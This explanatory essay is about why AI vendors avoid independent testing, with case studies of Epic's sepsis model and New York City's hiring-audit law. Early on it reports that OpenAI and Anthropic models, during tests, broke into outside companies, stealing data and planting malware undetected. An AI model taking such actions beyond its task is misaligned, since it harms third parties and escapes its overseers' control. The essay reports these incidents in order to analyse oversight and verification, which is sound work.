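# The verification paradox in AI: why those best placed to test AI systems often avoid independent testing

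## The conflict between access and independence

The company that builds an AI system is usually best placed to test it, because it has the model, the training data, the system's logs and the staff who know where to look. It also has the most to lose if somebody else tests the system freely and publishes the results. The term "verification paradox" describes this conflict, in which the company has reasons to avoid independent testing and most people without those reasons lack access.

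In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, from a test setup that a contractor had put online by mistake. The models stole data in one break-in and planted malware in another, and nobody caught this at the time. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who are campaigning for a bill to license outside verifiers, argue that if the two companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or forced their disclosure. This claim is a little strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's own security team noticed the intruder. It seems right for Anthropic, because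 although the three victims might eventually have found traces on their own machines, Anthropic held the records that tied the break-ins to a test.

The phrase "verification paradox" has no settled origin, and it names a problem rather than an established theory. Ordinary incentives explain the problem quite well, so it is not a paradox in the logical sense. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) uses "verification asymmetry" for the slightly different problem that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them.

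### Who tests, and with what access

A vendor is the company that builds an AI system and controls access to it. Vendors of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are usually called developers. A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses a system that someone else built. A third party is neither of these and has no stake in the result, which rules out both a hospital that tests a tool it has already bought and an auditor whom the vendor picks and pays.

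*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers usable definitions of evaluation, verification and audit. The paper is a proposal with nearly fifty authors, several of them from organisations that would do the auditing. Evaluation is any measurement of what a system can do or how it behaves, such as how often a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit draws on both to examine a system or an organisation in a structured way against stated claims or standards. When a vendor publishes a good score, the score comes from an evaluation. Confirming that the vendor ran the test it described, on the model it sells, requires verification, which readers of the score cannot do themselves.

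Testers also differ in how much of a system they can see. With black-box access they can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds some further information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's internals. Experiments are needed to measure how much more testers find at each level. But these levels cover only access to the model, and much of what matters lies elsewhere. An outsider with full white-box access to Anthropic's models would have learned nothing about the three break-ins, because the evidence was in the logs of old test runs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff as well.

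### Why a vendor tests in private and refuses an outside test

A vendor can care about safety and test its systems rigorously in-house, yet still be better off keeping outside testers away.

Suppose a system has a serious flaw with probability 0.3. A test catches the flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, so it finds one with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The test costs 5 and a repair costs 10. An unrepaired flaw costs the vendor 40 in refunds and lost customers, and costs outsiders 200. A clean public result brings the vendor 10 in extra business. A flaw that becomes public costs the vendor 60, even if the vendor repairs it, because customers, regulators and rivals all read the report.

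A vendor that runs a secret test has a 0.24 probability of finding the flaw. It would then spend 10 on the repair and avoid a loss of 40, saving 30. The test is worth 0.24 × 30 − 5 = 2.2, so a selfish vendor runs it.

If an outsider runs the same test and publishes the result, whatever it is, the vendor still gets the repair value of 7.2. It also gains 10 in the 76% of cases with a clean result, which adds 7.6, and loses 60 in the other 24%, which subtracts 14.4. The total is 7.2 + 7.6 − 14.4 − 5 = −4.6, so the vendor refuses. It would learn as much about its product as before, and the total is lower only because others would learn the result too.

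The vendor gains most from a third option, selective disclosure, in which it tests in private and publishes only a clean result. It gains the 7.6 and never loses the 14.4, so the test is worth 9.8, provided that buyers believe the result.

Raising the cost of the repair from 10 to 50 makes the problem much worse, because the vendor will not spend 50 to avoid a loss of 40, even if it knows about the flaw. A secret test would therefore cost the vendor 5 and gain it nothing. Outsiders still stand to lose 200, so the repair that the vendor won't make would prevent 240 of harm in total.

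| What the vendor does | Worth to vendor (repair costs 10) | Outsiders' expected loss | Worth to vendor (repair costs 50) | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Secret test | 2.2 | 12 | −5 | 60 |
| Test, publish any result | −4.6 | 12 | −11.8 | 60 |
| Test, publish only a clean result | 9.8 | 12 | 2.6 | 60 |

(If outsiders heed a published warning and keep away from the system, their loss in the third row of the right-hand case would be smaller. That is a large part of the argument for publishing.)

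In the bottom-right cell of the table, where repair is expensive, the vendor still tests, at a profit of 2.6, but only to have a result to advertise. If it finds a flaw, it withholds the report and sells the system anyway. A clean result obtained honestly cuts the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 8%. But a vendor that controls the testing can test repeatedly. A flawed system has a 20% chance of passing one test and, if the tests are independent, an 89% chance of passing at least one out of ten.

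The vendor also wants a higher detection rate when the results stay secret and a lower one when they are published. Raising the rate from 80% to 95% increases the secret test's value to the vendor to 3.55 and reduces the published test's value to −6.4. Economists have found something similar in markets where sellers choose how much their certificates reveal. *Test Design* predicts that simple pass/fail tests would dominate and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

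If the vendor lost less than about 41 from a published flaw, or gained more than about 16 from a clean result, it would choose a published test over no test. It would still prefer selective disclosure, and a larger reward for a clean result wouldn't change that, because the vendor collects the reward either way. To change that preference, buyers would have to penalize vendors that don't disclose their results.

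### Should buyers assume the worst?

According to a well-known result in economics, buyers will take a seller's silence about quality as a bad sign, which should push sellers to disclose and so remove the problem. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, describes it under its usual name, "unravelling".

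In a simple example, four vendors sell systems worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to a buyer. Each vendor knows its own system's value and can prove it for free. Buyers know the four values but not which system has which, so they will pay the average, 70, for any system whose vendor stays silent. The vendor at 100 therefore publishes its results. The average among the silent vendors drops to 60, so the vendor at 80 publishes too. That lowers the average to 50, and the vendor at 60 publishes. Only the last vendor stays silent, and buyers can infer that its system is worth 40. On this view, a disclosure law is unnecessary because buyers' suspicion of silence already leads vendors to publish, at no cost to the public.

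The argument is serious, and it applies to the worked example. If buyers penalized a silent vendor by just 4.6, the vendor would do as well with a published test as with no test. At a penalty of 60, the same as for a published flaw, it would gain nothing by hiding a finding.

But Grossman and Milgrom needed strong assumptions, and Dranove and Jin list eight of them. Some of the more demanding ones are that sellers know their own quality completely, quality varies along a single dimension, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers draw rational conclusions from silence. Several of these clearly fit AI vendors and their customers poorly.

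The most damaging failure, for present purposes, comes from vendors that have not tested at all. If buyers cannot tell whether a vendor ran a test, silence has an innocent explanation, and a vendor with a bad result can shelter behind it. The literature traces this case to Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, who wanted to know why managers sit on information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, carry the idea over to dangerous products. In their model each firm can pay to learn the harm *h* that its product will cause. The price of learning differs from firm to firm, so some firms find a test worthwhile and others do not. Buyers see neither the price nor the harm. They have to work out an expected harm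 for silent firms, which satisfies

E(*h* | silent) = *q* · E(*h*) + (1 − *q*) · E(*h* | *h* ≥ E(*h* | silent)),

where *q* is the chance that a silent firm really does not know. The first term covers the ignorant firms, whose products carry average risk. The second covers firms that looked and did not like what they saw. A firm that knows its *h* publishes only when *h* is below what buyers already assume of the silent.

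Suppose that harms range evenly from 0 to 100 and that half of all vendors have tested. The equation then gives an expected harm of about 59 for a silent vendor. Every tested vendor with a harm above 59 stays silent, which is 41% of those that tested, and a vendor whose system does 95 of harm sells it as though the figure were 59. Rational buyers are suspicious of silence, so they raise their estimate of a silent vendor's harm from 50 to 59. A higher estimate would be unfair to the majority of silent vendors, who have not tested and are hiding nothing. Those vendors would like to prove that they have not tested, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that they cannot, because a private auditor has no way to establish that a firm does not know something.

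Costs also complicate disclosure. Dranove and Jin report, from work of the early 1980s, that if publishing a result in a form others can trust costs money, only vendors above some threshold of quality will do it. The vendors that stay silent then again include more than the very worst.

Withholding information also sometimes brings no penalty. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player could show private information to another or withhold it. Players showed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback on their mistakes. A hospital or an employer that buys one AI system every few years gets very little such feedback. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have not usually displayed their hygiene reports until the law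 made them, and that no cigarette manufacturer, not even the maker of a less harmful brand, wanted to publicise long-term harms that would have put people off smoking altogether. AI developers could be in the same position as the cigarette manufacturers if a frank report on one model scared customers away from all of them.

The standard model also assumes that the people who might be harmed are the buyers, who can protect themselves by paying less. In the worked example, the 200 falls on outsiders, who may have bought nothing and so have no purchase to withhold. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into had no say in how Anthropic ran its tests. Even if customers were perfectly suspicious, that would do little to protect outsiders like these.

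### What a duty to disclose does to testing

If market incentives don't lead vendors to publish their test results, a legislature might require them to publish every test they run. In the worked example, this law leads the vendor to stop testing. It removes the two profitable options, secret testing and selective disclosure, and leaves a choice between a published test, worth −4.6 to the vendor, and no test, worth 0. The vendor can then truthfully report that it knows of no flaws, while outsiders' expected loss rises from 12 back to 60.

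Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found a stark form of the effect, which they described as "paradoxical": a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. The result follows from unravelling in a model where, as Polinsky and Shavell note, testing is free. Without a disclosure law, buyers assume that any seller would have run a free test and take silence as a sign of a bad result, so the seller has to test and publish to show otherwise. Under a strictly enforced disclosure law, buyers infer that a silent seller has not tested, so it can go on selling its product as one of average quality.

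Polinsky and Shavell assume that testing is costly and reach a more mixed conclusion. They agree that firms test less under compulsory disclosure, because firms that test can no longer hide bad results and firms that do not test are no longer suspected of hiding something. But the public learns whatever firms do find. Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could find no simple rule for when each one is. Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), however, concluded that sellers who may stay silent have too strong an incentive to gather information, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. The theory therefore does not rule out disclosure duties, but it suggests that a duty to disclose may be risky when nobody has to test.

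The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should make them publish all of it, but they doubt that such control can be perfect. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with heavier riders, and they don't require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose their product to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. A vendor under such a rule runs the required test but has no new reason to run any other. A fixed list of tests would presumably become outdated faster for AI systems than for mattresses, because AI developers revise their systems constantly and the failures often surprise their own engineers.

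Polinsky and Shavell also consider strict liability, under which the vendor pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. In their model, buyers then stop caring about product risk because they will be compensated, so the two disclosure regimes lead to the same outcome. In the worked example, making the vendor pay for the outsiders' harm of 200 raises the value of a secret test from 2.2 to 50.2 and of a published test from −4.6 to 43.4. The vendor would still prefer a secret test, but it would accept a published test over none and would pay for the repair even if it cost 50.

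### Good reasons for a closed door, and who gets through it

Developers have some legitimate reasons to refuse access. Their training methods are trade secrets, and an outsider who sees them could carry them to a competitor. For the most capable models, security is a more serious concern. Each additional person with access to a model's internals gives thieves another way to copy it, and some test reports would help people who want to misuse the model. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Access can also compromise users' privacy, because logs, which are often the best evidence of how a system behaves in practice, contain conversations and documents that users never agreed to show an auditor.

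These concerns justify care over the terms of access but rarely justify refusing it outright. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers of the business and penetration testers, the specialists they hire to attack their systems. They do so under tight rules, for example by letting a few named people read a document on site. But a vendor with something to hide will cite the same concerns about trade secrets, security and users' privacy as a vendor with nothing to hide, so an outsider who is refused access cannot tell which kind of vendor is refusing.

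The result is a two-tier system in which a few evaluators have money and privileged access, and most have neither. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. In the upper tier, a handful of organisations work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer has substantial influence over when they test, what they test and what they may publish. These evaluators have a valuable position that they could lose, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Researchers in the lower tier can criticise a model freely, but they may not have seen enough of it to know whether their criticisms are correct.

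Government evaluators do not always get the upper tier of access. Taylor set up the US government's AI testing centre, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in 2023. He now runs a company that develops AI with checkable outputs, so he has a stake in the subject. He says the centre needed evaluators working inside and alongside the frontier developers, but his team lacked both the funding and the access to put them there.

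## A hospital sepsis model tested by its customers

A hospital that buys an AI system may know little about how the vendor built it, but unlike most outside testers, it has records of what later happened to its patients, so it can check the system's predictions itself. Several American hospitals did this with the Epic Sepsis Model, but hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when the first large test appeared.

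In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The condition contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that sells electronic health records, built its sepsis warning model on data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has set.

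### The test at Michigan

In its documentation, Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1.

Checking such a figure requires the model's scores for thousands of patients and a record of which ones developed sepsis. Hospitals that run the model have this data, but journalists, patients' groups and university researchers without a hospital do not. Epic also kept its accuracy figures on a website for customers.

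Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) reported an early test of the model in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, using 8,206 stays in five Colorado hospitals. One of them worked for Epic. They found an area under the curve of 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score, and called the model moderately accurate. They also found that the model's score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis.

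The first large test was more damaging. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's area under the curve was 0.63.

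Michigan Medicine sent alerts at a score of 6 or more. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, so its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model caught 22 of them, missed 44, and flagged another 159 patients who did not have sepsis. Nurses and doctors have to check each of these 159 false alarms (the alert burden), and staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

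The model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the patients an alert might have helped. They made up 7% of all the patients with sepsis. Press reports mistakenly described them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but their share of that smaller group must be larger.

### Epic's reply

Epic rejected the findings. In the statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, ignored the tuning a hospital must do first, and overlooked the 183 patients whom the model would probably have caught in real use.

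The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen 6 for the hospital's own alerts, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The model missed two thirds of cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but caught no more cases. The threshold also has no effect on the area under the curve, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

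Epic's point about the 183 patients with delayed antibiotics is fair but incomplete. The model flagged 6,971 stays in all, or about 38 for each of those patients.

Epic also denied that the model was secret. The company told Fierce Healthcare, for its article *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. This may well be true, but a hospital can't tell from the formula how often the model is right. It has to run the model on patients and count, as the Michigan team did.

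Karandeep Singh, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which Singh considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. His team used criteria from federal health agencies and worked out when each patient first met them.

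Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the timing matters a great deal. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, changing only which of its predictions counted.

| Predictions that counted | Area under the curve | Cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
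| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the model looks excellent if late predictions count, but does no better than chance if they don't. This is probably because the formula's inputs include antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score rises, so the model is predicting what the doctor already suspects. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered some relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The seven-hour lag in Colorado had pointed to the same problem in 2019.

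Epic chose a definition under which the product did well, and customers who read only the headline figure could not tell how much it depended on that choice. This is not quite selective disclosure, because Epic may have had no bad result to hide.

Epic could also have objected that Michigan is only one health system, and a hard one to predict for. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old version's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, with the top of the range slightly above anything Epic had claimed. Michigan's figure of 0.63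 was right for Michigan, but a hospital elsewhere could not have assumed that it would get either that or Epic's 0.83.

Singh is an author of the 2021, 2024 and 2026 papers, so they are not fully independent. But a separate team in Houston found no better results for the first version. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, studied about 146,000 visits during 2023 and found that the model caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, again at a threshold of 6.

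### The revised model

Epic released a second version in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, so the paper's publication cannot have prompted the project. The new version is a more complex model built from many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, which it said did not exist when it developed the first version. That is plausible, but doctors published the definition in early 2016, before the Colorado hospitals licensed the model in 2017.

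Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its claim held up. The new version beat the old one at every site and on every measure. It also remained useful when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with an area under the curve of 0.80 to 0.90.

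False alarms remain a problem. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint, contains a similar result from another hospital population. The area under the curve was 0.86 when each patient counted once, using the whole stay, but 0.62 when every prediction counted separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A vendor could truthfully quote only the first figure, even though the second is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

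The 2026 results may also overstate the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. All four health systems had first retrained the model on their own data, so the study does not show how it performs without retraining. Doctors were already receiving the model's alerts during the test, which may have changed whom they tested and treated. Customers can test a product thoroughly, but they tend to do so after they have come to rely on it. These hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so they could not switch them off to run a silent trial, which would have avoided the alerts' influence on doctors.

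Since the Michigan paper was published, Epic has changed its model more than its disclosure habits. Wong and colleagues (2026) cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025 as the source for the company's accuracy figures. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan paper.

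### Which hospitals test

Most hospitals have far fewer resources than Michigan Medicine, which has data scientists and a medical school, and a national survey suggests that this affects whether they test models at all. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others. So about a quarter of all the hospitals were using predictive models whose accuracy they had never checked locally.

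Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. This is roughly the opposite of what patients need. A hospital that builds a model already knows a good deal about it. A poor, independent hospital that uses the model supplied with its record system has the most to learn from a test but the least money to run one. It also can't rely on a richer hospital's results. In the four-system study, the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

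The survey probably overstates how much hospitals test. Hospitals reported their own conduct, and one that had checked a single model out of twenty could presumably answer yes. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, reports that most hospitals evaluated some of their models but fewer evaluated all or most of them. It also reports that the share of hospitals using such models grew from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, with small, rural and independent hospitals less likely to use them.

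In an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to employ people who can do this testing. A tester needs only a model's scores and the patients' outcomes, however complicated the formula, so the doctors' fear that more complex models might make local testing impractical was largely misplaced for the second Epic model. The main barrier seems to be a shortage of staff and money.

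### The plan for shared laboratories

One remedy would be for hospitals to share the testing. At the end of 2023, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and start-ups, proposed a national network of about 30 "assurance laboratories". These would test AI products on data from different regions and populations before hospitals bought them. Officials in the Biden administration took up the idea, partly because the Food and Drug Administration lacked the staff to do the testing itself.

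Critics objected that the established companies would control the laboratories. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the venture capital firm a16z and others argued that representatives of Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic drove CHAI's leadership and would gain power over which products reached the market. Republican members of Congress complained in June 2024 that small businesses had no role in CHAI's governance. Four of them wrote again that winter, warning of conflicts of interest, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism*.

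The objection is sound, although some of the critics had an interest in the matter, since a16z invests in start-ups that the laboratories would have tested. A teaching hospital that develops its own models would have been judging its competitors and seeing their intellectual property. Separate ownership, published test methods and a right of appeal might have solved much of this problem. The objection is weaker against shared testing in general, because without it the data and the results stay with the established vendors and the richest hospitals.

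When about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in October 2024, they were still discussing more basic questions: who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay for a test, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. At the time, Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

Anderson later said that the plan collapsed early in 2025, though CHAI announced no change until June. He now calls the idea a mistake and says that hospitals turned out to want help monitoring the tools they already had. He recalled that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI began recommending companies that sell monitoring software instead. Such software may be useful to hospitals that can afford it, but it does not give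 them a third party's assessment of a product before they buy it.

CHAI's closest thing to an assurance laboratory was a partnership with BeeKeeper AI, announced in May 2025. Two medical schools supplied patient data with the identities removed, and vendors could test heart failure models on it inside a secure system. The arrangement is meant to let a tester run a vendor's model on hospital data without the vendor handing over the model or the hospital handing over the data, which addresses a common reason for refusing access.

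In October 2025 two Trump administration officials, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and Food and Drug Administration head Marty Makary, accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body and refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. O'Neill also called it a potential "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition soon afterwards. By his own account, Anderson had given up the laboratories months earlier, although Becker's Hospital Review, in *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, still reported that CHAI had two certified ones. In February 2026 CHAI told its partner companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

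Smaller efforts have taken over part of the work. The American Heart Association is setting up a laboratory with Dandelion Health, a data company, to test predictive models much as CHAI originally planned. It will cover cardiovascular and related diseases, so a rural hospital will still have to find out for itself whether its sepsis alerts work.

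## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model chose to, and many others never tested theirs. New York City has tried to make testing compulsory for employers that use software to screen job applicants. Its Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, not the vendor that built the software.

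### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement about whom to hire or promote. A program that ranks CVs could qualify, but a spreadsheet or junk-mail filter does not.

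The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

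The law sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that a bad audit result does not require an employer to take any specific action, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward, and then divides it by the selection rate of the most selected group:

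impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations of the two. The city's rules include a made-up example with 2,571 applicants, and these are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
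| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selected 95 of 226 Black men, a rate of 42.0%. White men had the highest rate, 52.2%, so the impact ratio for Black men is 42.0 ÷ 52.2, or about 0.81. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that needs a closer look. In the city's example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. They make up less than 2% of the applicants, so the auditor may omit their ratio if the summary gives their numbers and the reason for the omission.

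When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. That cutoff may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, while the audit would still show a ratio of 1.

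Such an audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks good workers. Employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed, whereas a hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis. The law doesn't require testing for bias by age or disability either. An audit that met only the city's minimum would therefore have missed the problem in federal regulators' first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which they settled in 2023. The system in that case automatically screened out older applicants.

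### What employers and vendors decide

The employer decides whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. An employer that weighs a score and an interview equally is therefore not covered, but it would be if it gave the score slightly more weight. Outsiders cannot see these weights. Software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied.

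The employer, or the vendor on its behalf, chooses and hires the auditor. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and the definition of independence does not mention the audit fee.

The data often come from the vendor. In the example above, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor records from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on such a pooled audit only if it contributes its own data, but the rules set no minimum share. The pooled employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs, so a warehouse's results could dilute a bank's. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, whose study of the law is discussed below, note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access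 to the vendor's system and training data. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Narrow audits and broad claims

Some vendors had bought audits before the law existed. Pymetrics, whose software assessed candidates by how they played a set of online games, paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine it. The researchers inspected the source code and confirmed that the company checked its hiring models against the four-fifths rule, as it claimed. Pymetrics could then truthfully advertise an independent audit, even though the researchers had not examined whether people who did well at the games also did well at the job.

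HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, hired the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of algorithms. Her firm examined only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. In January 2021 HireVue announced that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias, a claim readers could easily take to cover everything it sold.

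Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) reported the pymetrics audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a paper co-written by pymetrics staff. They defended this kind of cooperation by arguing that companies need a reason to take part in audits. That is a fair point, since the Northeastern team saw source code, which an auditor can do the calculations required by Local Law 144 without seeing. But such cooperation gives the vendor a say in what the auditor examines, and the public mostly hears the conclusion.

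The city's law has not stopped vendors from making such claims. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed", sometimes when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

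Two other auditors, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing company Eticas.ai, describe the law's tests as a minimum in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). They also list problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data. In interviews with other researchers, auditors complained that they struggled to get the data they needed, and worried that the loose rules would let bad actors pick favourable results.

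### Why a missing report proves little

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, about five months after enforcement began. Of the 391 employers the students checked, 18 (about 5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices.

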